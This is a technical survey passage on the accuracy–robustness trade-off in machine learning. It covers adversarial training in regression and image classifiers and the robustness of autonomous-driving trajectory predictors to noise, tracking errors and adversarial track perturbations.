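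In linear regression, accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data, according to Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. They assume independent inputs and limit the size of the attacker's change, measured as the root of the sum of squares. The best weights against an attack are then the true weights, all shrunk by the same factor. In the case they plot, noise makes up half the variance of y and the limit is 0.5. Their formulas imply that shrinking the weights by a fifth raises the clean squared error by 4% and lowers the worst-case squared error by about 10%. Shrinking them by about half gives the lowest worst-case error, 14% below the original, but raises the clean error by 23%, so here too the first gains in robustness require little loss of accuracy.

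Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, extend the analysis to other kinds of limit and to correlated inputs. They identify a "free lunch" threshold of clean error. A model allowed at least that much clean error can be as robust as any linear model, to within a constant factor. Reducing clean error below the threshold may reduce robustness.

### Choosing a balance with TRADES

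*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's robust error into two parts. Robust error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong or that an attacker can make it get wrong. The first part, natural error, is the share of clean inputs that it gets wrong. The second, boundary error, is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to change the answer. With shifts of 0.6, the average of the weak features has a natural error of 0.1% and a boundary error of 99.7%, while the strong feature has a natural error of 5% and no boundary error.

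A trajectory predictor's miss rate under attack splits the same way, into cases it misses on clean tracks and cases it hits on clean tracks but would miss after a perturbation. Errors in metres have no boundary between hit and miss, but the regression formula similarly separates them into the clean error and the change in output that the perturbation causes.

TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues propose, minimises the sum of two penalties, one for wrong answers on clean inputs and one for the largest change that a permitted perturbation can make to the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The parameter 1/λ sets the weight of the second penalty. When 1/λ is very small, the method amounts to ordinary training, and when it is very large, it pushes the model towards giving the same output for every input. Zhang and colleagues varied 1/λ on CIFAR-10, a collection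 of small photographs in ten classes.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the setting from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by less than 2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 11 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 1. On handwritten digits, going through the full range of settings lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised accuracy under attack by more than 4 points, perhaps because the task is easier.

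TRADES lets an engineer choose a balance between clean accuracy and robustness, but the figures do not show how much of the lost clean accuracy is unavoidable. A different training method or a larger dataset might improve both.

### Too little data to find the right model

Even if some model is perfect on both clean and perturbed inputs, there may be too little data to find it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that with too little data, adding correctly labeled examples to the training set can make a model less accurate.

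Their simplest case is a linear model with three weights. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training example has inputs (0, 0, 1) and the answer 1. Many sets of weights fit it exactly, and the smallest is (0, 0, 1). A second example has inputs (1, 1, 0) and also the answer 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, so the smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1). The second example halves the error in the first weight but makes the second weight, which was correct, wrong by ½. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

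The same thing can happen with perturbed examples. In another of their cases, the true function is a staircase, and a smooth curve has to pass through a few points on it. With the original points alone, the curve is nearly a straight line and follows the overall slope well. Perturbed copies of the points show that the function is flat nearby. The curve bends to fit these flat stretches and ends up far from the staircase in regions with little data.

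If this explanation is right, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the dataset grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training raised clean accuracy with few examples, most clearly for handwritten digits, and lowered it with many. Javanmard and colleagues derive the same pattern for linear regression. Both findings can hold if the loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks. Raghunathan and colleagues note that Min and colleagues proved such a pattern for small perturbations in simple models. With perturbations large enough to change the true answer, the loss remained regardless of the amount of data.

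Raghunathan and colleagues also studied a remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and a second model then trains adversarially on these and the original data. They prove that, in linear regression without noise, the second model's clean error is no higher than the first's. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra images, the method raised an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training still had a higher clean accuracy, 95.2%, so the extra data reduced the trade-off but did not remove it.

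The effect on accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on rotated and shifted images, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, even without extra data.

Developers of trajectory predictors have less need for a model to label their data, because a recording shows where each road user went a few seconds later. They can collect more labelled data by driving more, though rare manoeuvres will remain scarce.

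### Is the trade-off avoidable?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that real image data does not make the trade-off inevitable. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes was 0.212 apart, while attacks in standard experiments change each pixel by at most 0.031. The other three datasets they checked also had wide gaps between classes, except for a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

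They prove that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and also robust to perturbations of size r. A perturbed cat image is at most r from the cats and at least r from everything else, so its nearest class is still "cat". In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the weak features of the two classes overlap, and the attacker can shift them by twice their mean.

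The proof assumes full knowledge of where each class lies, which a training set cannot provide. Separation between the training images is also weak evidence about new ones, since two photographs of the same cat will usually differ by far more than 0.031 in some pixel. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training cut clean accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5%, even though the network classified 99.8% of its clean training images correctly. They attribute the drop to poor generalisation from training images to new ones. Adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, to TRADES raised accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7% on clean images and from 48.6% to 52.3% under attack.

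Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the trade-off to the usual definition of robust error, which compares the model's output on a perturbed input with the right answer for the original input. If the true probability of "cat" is 90% for one image and 70% for a slightly altered version, this definition penalises a model that gives both probabilities correctly. Training on it favours models whose output changes too little. Pang and colleagues instead compare each output with the right answer for the perturbed input. A model that gives the true probabilities everywhere then has no clean or robust error.

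This removes the conflict in principle, but the true probabilities near a training image are unknown, so developers must minimise an approximation. A large network trained with a squared-error loss derived from this approach and a lower weight on robustness reached 88.6% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 61.0% under attack. An earlier method reached 86.0% and 60.7%. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off remains in practice when data are limited.

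Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, propose a new cause of the trade-off. They studied images that a network classifies correctly but can misclassify after a perturbation a tenth of the usual size. Weakening or removing the training perturbations for these images alone hardly changed the network's robustness and could improve its clean accuracy. They conclude that full-size perturbations of such images complicate the decision boundary for no benefit. Some of the usual loss of clean accuracy is therefore avoidable, but the experiment does not show how much.

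### When the right answer is a future path

In their replies, Yang and Pang both make assumptions about the right answer that are reasonable for photographs but often fail for traffic. Yang and colleagues warn that self-driving depends on "a much broader notion of robustness" than researchers had studied.

Their theorem requires a gap between inputs with different answers. Suppose two cars have been travelling at a steady 15 m/s, with identical tracks, and one begins to brake at 3 m/s² just as the predictor makes its forecast. Three seconds later they are 13.5 metres apart. Because their past tracks are identical, there is no gap between the inputs, and no single predicted path can be right for both cars.

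Measurement errors can cause the same problem for cars whose pasts differ. Half a second after a car starts to brake, it is 37.5 centimetres behind where it would otherwise have been. If it keeps braking, it will be 18.4 metres behind after another 3 seconds. If tracking errors can reach 37.5 centimetres, the track of a steadily moving car can look exactly like that of the braking one. A model that predicts the braking car perfectly will then be 18.4 metres wrong about the steady one. To reduce this worst-case error to 9.2 metres, the model must also be 9.2 metres wrong about cars that really are braking. As in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the conflict arises because one input has two right answers.

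A model that treats every track within ε of steady motion as steady cannot respond to braking at a rate a until √(2ε/a) seconds after the braking begins. At 3 m/s², the delay is 0.08 seconds when ε is 1 centimetre, 0.31 seconds when it is 14 centimetres and 1.15 seconds when it is 2 metres. Some of the trade-off is therefore unavoidable, but that part is small when ε is small. If a predictor loses much clean accuracy when trained to resist errors of a centimetre, the more likely causes are too little data or a poor training method.

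The definition that Pang and colleagues propose suits only some perturbations of a track. If another driver really brakes, the future changes and so should the prediction. The usual definition would wrongly count this change as an error, but the proposed definition would not. If the tracker mistakenly reports that a steady car is braking, however, the car's future is unchanged, and the usual definition correctly measures the prediction's error. For image classifiers, Pang and colleagues can treat the two definitions as equivalent in testing because they assume that a small perturbation never changes an image's most likely class. For the track that appears to show braking, a model that predicts braking has an error of zero under the proposed definition and 18.4 metres under the usual one. Anyone who tests a predictor on altered tracks therefore has to specify whether each alteration represents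 a real manoeuvre or a measurement error.

Predicting several paths reduces the conflict on some metrics. A model that predicts both a braking path and a steady one from either track can have a low minFDE6 whether or not the track is accurate. However, the planner still needs the model's estimate of which path is more likely, and that estimate remains as vulnerable to tracking errors as a single predicted path.

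## Which inputs do trajectory predictors rely on too much?

A trajectory predictor can use a road user's own recent motion, the map, and the tracks of neighbouring road users, of whom there may be dozens at a busy junction. Most neighbours reveal little about where the target is going, so their tracks are an obvious place to look for the weak, easily broken patterns that Tsipras and colleagues describe. But a model may also be sensitive to an input because it uses that input badly. Accuracy on new, unperturbed scenes helps to distinguish the two cases. It falls if the model stops using a fragile pattern that was improving its predictions, and rises if the model stops using an input that was making them worse.

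### The latest position and velocity

In *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024) tested how much each input affects the error of two predictors, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, on a small version of nuScenes. They changed each input by half its range in the data (40 metres for position and 15 m/s for velocity) and recorded the percentage rise in average displacement error (ADE). Changes to the track history raised the error more than a hundredfold on average, and nearly all of this effect came from the most recent position and velocity.

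Errors of 40 metres would disrupt any predictor, and Gibson and colleagues attribute the result to the models' design. Trajectron++ feeds its output into equations of motion that start from the latest position and velocity. AgentFormer predicts movement relative to the latest position, then adds that position back. An error in the starting point therefore passes directly into the forecast, as it does in two-point extrapolation. When the starting point in Trajectron++ was left intact, the median rise in error was 83.4% for the track history and 85.5% for the map image.

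Small changes to the map image had more worrying effects. Changing each pixel value by 1% of its range raised the median error by 17.8% in Trajectron++ and 17.3% in AgentFormer. In one scene, an imperceptible change to the map increased Trajectron++'s error from 1.34 to 4.79 metres. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the small changes add up because the image has so many pixels.

An input can have a large effect on a prediction without making it more accurate. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much each input improved accuracy and found that nearly all the improvement came from the target's own past. On nuScenes, Trajectron++ had an average error of 0.49 metres for its best path both with and without neighbours. A random road user added to the scene contributed about as much as a real neighbour. In basketball data, however, removing the other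 players and the ball raised the model's final error by 69%, so the model can learn interactions when they matter enough.

Some newer systems that plan the car's own path from camera images also rely on past motion. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports that removing the car's motion history from one such planner changed the planned forward motion about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The cameras had more influence on steering.

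### Deleting road users who should not matter

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested in *Causal Agents* whether predictors ignore irrelevant road users. Five people reviewed each scene in the validation set of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked every road user who would influence a human driving the recording car. Only 13% of road users were marked by at least one reviewer, and these were labelled causal. The researchers then deleted the non-causal road users and asked three kinds of predictor to forecast the recording car's path.

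Deletion barely changed the average error. For the predictor MultiPath++, minADE6 rose from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. The error in individual scenes changed far more, rising or falling by an average of 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the average error before deletion. Across all the models tested, this figure was between 25% and 38%. These changes largely cancel out in the average because deletion improved the prediction in 43% of scenes. For MultiPath++, the net and absolute changes imply that the scenes deletion made worse added 0.08 metres to the average error, while those it improved removed 0.06 metres.

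Roelofs and colleagues offer several explanations for the sensitivity. Overfitting may be one, since sensitivity grew when training continued after the validation error had begun to rise. Nearly empty scenes may also have been too rare in training. Some models seemed to infer the road layout from other vehicles rather than the map, since after the deletions they predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road.

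Two remedies improved both accuracy and robustness. Randomly dropping stationary road users during training lowered the error of one version of MultiPath++ on unperturbed scenes from 0.900 to 0.819 metres, and the average change in error per scene under perturbation from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. Training on the full dataset instead of a tenth of it lowered the error on unperturbed scenes from 1.222 to 0.900 metres and the relative change under perturbation from 37% to 25%.

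*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the deletion test may overstate the problem. The reviewers did not have to mark indirect influences, such as the first car in a queue, whose braking eventually affects cars further back. They also judged road users one at a time, whereas the test removes all the unmarked ones at once. In simulated crowds, where scenes can be rerun without certain people, removing more than two "non-causal" neighbours often changed the target's actual path, not just the predicted one. Some of the changes in predictions that Roelofs and colleagues measured could therefore have been appropriate.

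In the same simulations, six predictors estimated the effect of removing one non-causal neighbour with an error of only 2 to 5 centimetres, but the error for a causal neighbour was 33 to 72 centimetres. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a model that used no information about neighbours would have almost no error for non-causal ones. Still, Rahimi and colleagues found that a leading predictor usually underestimated the influence of causal neighbours, especially when it was indirect. On this evidence, predictors underestimate the influence of causal neighbours more than they overestimate that of non-causal ones, though results from simulated pedestrians may not apply to traffic.

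### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, measured the effect of each neighbour separately, using a method from game theory called the Shapley value. It is the average change in the model's error when neighbour i joins the scene, over every possible set S of the other neighbours:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

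Here n is the number of neighbours, |S| is the number of neighbours in the set S, and v(S) is the error when the model receives only the neighbours in S. The factorials weight every order in which the neighbours could join equally.

Suppose a model's error is 1.2 metres with no neighbours, 0.9 with only neighbour A, 1.3 with only neighbour B, and 1.1 with both. Adding A lowers the error by 0.3 if A is added first and by 0.2 if it is added after B, so A's Shapley value is the average change, −0.25. Adding B raises the error by 0.1 if B is added first and by 0.2 if it is added after A, so B's Shapley value is +0.15. Jost and colleagues call a helpful neighbour like A a super agent and a harmful one like B a confounding agent. Removing B and keeping A lowers the error from 1.1 to 0.9 metres.

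An exact calculation for 24 neighbours would require running the model on nearly 17 million subsets, so they averaged over a random sample of orders instead. They measured error by the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model gives the true path a low probability. They tested QEANet and LAformer on nuScenes. They tested MTR and EDA on a fifth of the Waymo data, and BeTop, which predicts the paths of two road users together, on all of it. The table gives the average error of the best path, in metres, when each model received no neighbours, all of them, or only the helpful ones.

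| Model | No neighbours | All | Helpful only | Share of benefit cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.116 | 1.053 | 0.961 | 59% |
| LAformer | 1.024 | 0.948 | 0.882 | 46% |
| BeTop | 1.221 | 0.988 | 0.912 | 25% |
| EDA | 0.841 | 0.673 | 0.667 | 3% |
| MTR | 0.893 | 0.700 | 0.695 | 3% |

For QEANet, the helpful neighbours lower the error by 15.5 centimetres and the harmful ones add back 9.2. Removing the harmful ones reduces the miss rate from 47.9% to 44.3%. Jost and colleagues conclude that the two effects often nearly cancel out, which is a fair description of QEANet but not of MTR and EDA. For those two models, harmful neighbours add about half a centimetre, while neighbours as a whole cut the error by a fifth.

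The "helpful only" figures are also a best case that a working predictor might not reach, because the selection requires knowing the true future. If a neighbour's track shifted predictions in random directions, some would move closer to the truth by luck, and this method would count the track as helpful in those cases.

Some evidence suggests that luck plays a large part in which neighbours help a model's predictions. When Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times from different random starting points, the helpful neighbours differed between versions almost as much as if they had been picked at random. Repeated runs of a single trained version gave consistent results. For MTR, the neighbours that human reviewers marked as causal were only slightly more likely than chance to be helpful. Harmful neighbours also worsened QEANet's predictions much more on validation scenes than on training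 scenes.

### Limiting what reaches the predictor

The remedy that Jost and colleagues tested is a conditional information bottleneck, an extra module that compresses the information about neighbours before the model combines it with the map. During training, the module minimises

L = −I(Y; T | X₂) + β I(X₁; T | X₂)

where X₁ is the information about neighbours, T its compressed version, X₂ the target's own history and Y the target's future path. I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards T for helping to predict the future beyond what the target's own history reveals. The second penalises T for everything it retains about the neighbours, and β sets the size of the penalty. A very large β would produce a model that ignores neighbours entirely.

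In the next table, sensitivity is the average change in error per scene as a percentage of the clean error. The perturbation is random noise in the tracks for QEANet and LAformer, and deletion of non-causal road users for MTR and EDA.

| Model | Clean error (m) | With bottleneck | Sensitivity | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 | 1.042 | 1.48% | 1.33% |
| LAformer | 0.948 | 0.985 | 2.06% | 0.71% |
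| MTR | 0.673 | 0.664 | 12.7% | 11.6% |
| EDA | 0.654 | 0.640 | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| BeTop | 0.988 | 1.018 | – | – |

Accuracy improved slightly in three models but fell by 4% in LAformer and 3% in BeTop. QEANet's gain was smaller than the variation between training runs. The gain was also about as large when the model received no neighbours, so better use of neighbours cannot explain it.

LAformer has by far the largest improvement in sensitivity, but the bottleneck still makes it less accurate on both clean and noisy tracks. On clean tracks, its average error is 0.948 metres without the bottleneck and 0.985 metres with it. Under noise, the error rises by at most 2.06% without the bottleneck, to 0.968 metres, and falls by at most 0.71% with it, to 0.978 metres.

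The bottleneck also made MTR and EDA less sensitive to the deletion of causal road users. Jost and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it may not be, since a prediction should change when a road user who matters disappears. They acknowledge that the bottleneck does not help the models tell causal road users from non-causal ones.

In *Curb Your Attention*, Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a predictor this distinction. Their model, CRiTIC, estimates which road users influence which others and blocks information from the rest. The share of links it keeps between road users is adjustable. Compared with the same model without this component, keeping 20% of the links raised clean error from 0.385 to 0.395 metres and reduced sensitivity to the deletion of non-causal road users from 23.6% to 15.4%. Keeping 4% raised the error to 0.426 metres and reduced the sensitivity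 to 9.4%. But MTR, on which CRiTIC is based, had a lower error than either version, both before the deletions (0.384 metres) and after them (0.407, against 0.413 and 0.441). Ahmadi and colleagues note that a model that ignored all neighbours would score 100% on robustness, so the score means little without a measure of how much the model uses its neighbours.

### Fragile features or poor use of context?

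Most of this evidence points to poor use of context. Harmful neighbours make predictions worse even on clean scenes, and the gap between training and validation scenes suggests that the models have memorised coincidences. The disagreement between training runs also fits this explanation, but it is weaker evidence because a model with many interchangeable weak features might also rely on different ones in each run. Dropping stationary road users and adding training data improved both clean accuracy and robustness, which would be unlikely if the models depended on fragile features.

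CRiTIC provides the best evidence for fragile features. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that an unrestricted model gains a little accuracy from irrelevant neighbours but becomes more fragile as a result, as the theory predicts. CRiTIC had a higher ADE than MTR in familiar settings (0.19 metres against 0.14) but a lower one in new locations and driving scenarios (0.39 against 0.42). However, the two models' final errors in the new settings were equal, and CRiTIC was slightly more accurate than MTR on the standard Waymo validation data. If models do rely on fragile features, the gain in clean accuracy seems to range from nothing to about 5 centimetres, depending on the test.

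Predictors are sensitive to the latest position and velocity for a different reason. These are among the most informative inputs, so a predictor should react to them. How strongly it should react depends on how accurate they are, as with the Kalman filter, but the predictor usually has no measure of that accuracy.

### Telling the predictor how reliable each input is

Da Silva Martins and colleagues supply that information by attaching an estimate of uncertainty to every past position. The predictor receives five numbers per position instead of two: the coordinates, a standard deviation for each, and the correlation between their errors. If the tracker has several candidate detections for a pedestrian, with positions μₖ, covariances Cₖ and weights wₖ that add up to 1, the combined covariance is

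C = Σₖ wₖCₖ + Σₖ wₖ(μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

where μ is the weighted average position. The first term represents the imprecision of each detection and the second represents doubt about which detection belongs to the pedestrian. With two equally likely detections 1 metre apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the variance along the line between them is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, which gives a standard deviation of 0.58 metres. The individual covariances are rough, since they depend only on the size of the detection box and the detector's confidence.

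The researchers tested three pedestrian predictors on a real tracker's output from a surveillance video of Oxford. All versions in this table receive the uncertainty estimates. The errors are averages in metres for the best of 20 paths.

| Training | MART | VISTA | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 0.81 | 1.57 | 0.91 |
| Clean tracks, with a Kalman filter in testing | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
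| Tracker output | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Clean tracks with simulated tracking errors | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| The same, guided by a model trained on clean tracks | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Uncertainty estimates are evidently of little use to a model that has never been trained on unreliable positions. In a separate comparison, Da Silva Martins and colleagues trained VISTA on simulated errors with and without the estimates. Its error was 0.72 metres without them, 0.67 with them, and 0.64 when the model also output the uncertainty of its own predictions. Training on noisy tracks therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the estimates reduce the error by about another 5 centimetres.

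These tests all use noisy tracks, so they don't show whether the method reduces accuracy on clean ones. In principle it should lose less accuracy than noisy training alone, because the model can react strongly to positions marked as reliable and cautiously to the others. An attacker could defeat the method by sending false positions marked as reliable.

The same approach works for maps that the car builds from its own sensors as it drives. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports that predictors were more accurate when the uncertainty estimates included how errors in a map point's two coordinates vary together than when the estimates treated those errors as independent. Accuracy improved further when the model used the vehicle's motion to determine when to use the estimates. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) extends the idea to errors shared between points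 on the same lane line or road edge, as when a whole kerb appears too far to the left.

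## Are the more accurate trajectory predictors the more fragile ones?

In experiments, the more accurate predictors have mostly stayed ahead under random noise, but some have fallen far behind less accurate ones under deliberate attack. Most predictors on public leaderboards were trained on clean tracks. The results only partly match what we would expect if their accuracy came from reacting strongly to every detail of a track, as the two-point forecast does. In that case, the most accurate predictors should degrade most when tracks contain errors.

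### Random noise

Salehi and colleagues tested five predictors whose trained versions are public: DeMo (6th on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard at the time), DeMo++ (8th), QCNet (13th), Forecast-MAE (80th) and SIMPL (134th). All five use transformers, neural networks that weigh every part of their input against every other part, and all were trained on the original Argoverse 2 tracks.

The tests include sensor noise in position, speed and heading. This noise grows with distance, and at 140 metres the heading error has a standard deviation of 8 degrees. The sensors always detect a road user within 90 metres unless another vehicle is in the way. Detection becomes steadily less likely between 90 and 140 metres and is impossible beyond that. When the sensors do not detect a road user, its position comes by radio, with larger errors than the sensors produce.

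Sensor noise alone raises the minFDE6 of DeMo++ from 1.12 to 1.39 metres. Radio noise of half a metre brings it to 1.88 metres, and radio noise of 2 metres brings it to 3.40 metres. With 2 metres of radio noise, the error rises by about 37% even for road users that the car's own sensors saw for more than 90% of their history. Salehi and colleagues attribute this rise to the few positions received by radio. However, sensor noise alone raises the average error by 24%, so the radio positions may account for only part of the rise.

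With 2-metre radio noise, the minFDE6 of DeMo++ and QCNet stays below 4 metres, while SIMPL's reaches about 5 metres and Forecast-MAE's is higher still. Salehi and colleagues conclude that lower-ranked models are more sensitive to noise. However, this ranking uses absolute error, so a model can rank higher under noise simply because it was more accurate without it. The evidence on relative degradation is more limited, but it also suggests that lower-ranked models are more sensitive. Noise multiplies the error by up to six across all five models, but by at most four for DeMo++ on any measure. When the researchers filtered the inputs to two of the models with a Kalman filter, 2-metre noise multiplied errors by up to about 2.5 for DeMo++ and 4 for Forecast-MAE.

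However, the order of robustness does not closely match the leaderboard. Forecast-MAE did worse than SIMPL despite ranking 54 places higher, and DeMo++ was the most robust model overall although DeMo ranked above it. QCNet's errors in metres were similar to DeMo++'s, but its miss rate was much higher. The finding therefore depends on a gap between three strong models and two weaker ones, which also differ in design.

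### Missing maps, late detections and a wrong heading

*Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) compares four models on Waymo data, with added faults that the researchers had met when running predictors in a real vehicle. They removed the map, removed all past observations except the latest, or turned the latest heading by 90 degrees. Two of the models, MultiPath++ and MotionCNN, use the map and the surrounding traffic. The third is an LSTM, an older type of network, which here uses only the target's own track. The fourth assumes constant velocity. The table gives the average error in metres over eight seconds, using the best path when a model predicts several.

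| Model | Clean | No map | One observation | Heading off by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 |
| LSTM | 5.16 | 5.16 | 9.44 | 23.45 |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 | 3.96 | 18.74 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 | 2.49 | 20.70 |

MultiPath++ is the most accurate model on clean data and remains so without a map or without a history. In both cases its error also grows less than MotionCNN's, in metres and as a ratio. MotionCNN's error grows more without a history because its input images show positions but not speeds, so it cannot infer speed from a single observation.

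An incorrect heading for the target makes all three networks less accurate than the constant-velocity model. Before making a prediction, the software rotates the scene so that the target faces a fixed direction, so an error in the target's heading also misrotates the map and all the other road users. The constant-velocity model avoids this error because it uses the velocity directly and not the heading. The fragility comes from this common preparation step, and a less accurate network with the same step has it too.

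The heading error raises the LSTM's prediction error by 18.3 metres, MotionCNN's by 17.4 and MultiPath++'s by 19.4. As ratios, these increases multiply the models' errors by 4.5, 13.5 and 15.4 respectively, which makes the more accurate models appear more fragile. The ratios differ mainly because the models' clean errors differ. Those clean errors are not quite comparable, since MotionCNN and MultiPath++ offer several paths and the score counts only the best.

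Some individual predictions improved when the map or the history was removed. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not learned how the elements of a scene are truly related. That may be right, but luck must explain some of the improvements, and it may also explain some of the helpful neighbours that Jost and colleagues identified. On average, losing the map raised the error of MultiPath++ by 72%, so the model got a good deal of useful information from it.

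### The first attacks

The best-known evidence that accurate predictors are fragile comes from attacks. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) considered an adversary who drives near a self-driving car along a slightly altered path to mislead its predictor. Their attack moves each past position by up to 1 metre while keeping speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of their dataset averages. Over ten combinations of model and dataset, it raised the average displacement error (ADE) by a mean of 167%. On one urban dataset, shifts of at most 20 centimetres still raised the error by 86%.

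Trajectron++ was the most accurate of the three models on clean tracks in all three datasets. Under attack, a simpler network called FQA was more accurate than Trajectron++ on two of them, Apolloscape (city streets) and NGSIM (highways). The table gives the ADE in metres for those two datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | FQA | 2.37 | 5.64 |
| Apolloscape | Trajectron++ | 1.31 | 7.11 |
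| NGSIM | FQA | 5.44 | 7.05 |
| NGSIM | Trajectron++ | 2.31 | 9.64 |

Zhang and colleagues explain that FQA predicts mainly from the last two positions, so changes to the rest of the track have little effect. Trajectron++ also uses quantities such as speed and acceleration, which an attacker can alter at any point of the track.

This seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which the forecast from two positions was by far the most sensitive. The sampling rate explains some of the difference. Positions in Apolloscape are half a second apart rather than a tenth, so the same position error changes the estimated speed only a fifth as much. The attack also limits acceleration, so it can't move the last two positions freely in opposite directions.

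A third model, GRIP++, does not fit a simple pattern. On Apolloscape, its clean error of 1.97 metres was between those of the other two models, but its error under attack was 7.14 metres, about the same as that of Trajectron++.

### Attacks that a car could drive

An attack can make a predictor look fragile by feeding it tracks that no vehicle could produce. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on Trajectron++ with L-GAP, a set of left turns that people made in a driving simulator. An attack that could move each past position by up to 0.9 metres, with no other limit, raised the ADE from 0.115 to 4.05 metres. To follow the altered tracks, a car would have needed an average acceleration of 53 m/s², more than five times that of gravity, and turns with a radius of about 5 centimetres.

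Zhang and colleagues' method did little better here, with an error of 3.07 metres and an average acceleration of 49 m/s². But L-GAP includes some crashes, which makes limits taken from the data very loose. The method may produce more realistic tracks from ordinary traffic.

Schumann and colleagues instead alter the acceleration a and the curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the turning radius. They then calculate the car's speed v and heading θ from

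v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t)Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t)κ(t)Δt

and move the car a distance v(t+1)Δt in the direction θ(t+1). The attack can change each acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and must keep it within the range found in the dataset. It can change each curvature by at most 0.05 per metre, and no turn may have a radius below 5 metres.

The search starts from the real track and takes 100 steps. Each step changes the accelerations and curvatures in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then cuts any change that exceeds its limit back to that limit. A penalty keeps the altered positions close to the original ones. For a position that has moved by d metres, the penalty is −ln(d_max − d), which grows without bound as d approaches the limit d_max.

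The attack also has to leave the car able to complete its original manoeuvre. If it alters the past so that the car reaches a junction too fast to turn left, a prediction that the car will go straight would be correct, but the score would count it as an error. To prevent this, the attack continues the altered track into the future and keeps it near the path the car actually took. The attack raised the ADE to 1.03 metres with limits on the past track alone, but to only 0.25 metres with limits on the future as well. Most of the 4-metre error therefore depended on impossible tracks or on altered pasts that no longer fitted the recorded future.

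The search for the largest average error reached an ADE of 0.25 metres, but it missed a more harmful track within the same limits. A search for the largest final error found that track, which had an ADE of 0.58 metres. One model may therefore look more robust than another simply because the search worked less well on it.

### One model, two datasets

Under this type of attack, Trajectron++ looks robust on one dataset and extremely fragile on another. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) compares Trajectron++ with another predictor, ADAPT, on L-GAP and on rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts. The table gives the ADE in metres without the paper's smoothing defence. The last three columns show attacks with different limits on how far a position may move.

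| Dataset | Model | Clean | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-GAP | Trajectron++ | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| L-GAP | ADAPT | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| rounD | Trajectron++ | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| rounD | ADAPT | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |

On the left turns, Trajectron++ is more accurate than ADAPT under every attack, and its error grows by fewer metres. ADAPT looks more robust only when each model's error is measured relative to its clean value, and only at the 1-metre limit, where ADAPT's error rises to 2.5 times its clean value and Trajectron++'s to 4.3 times.

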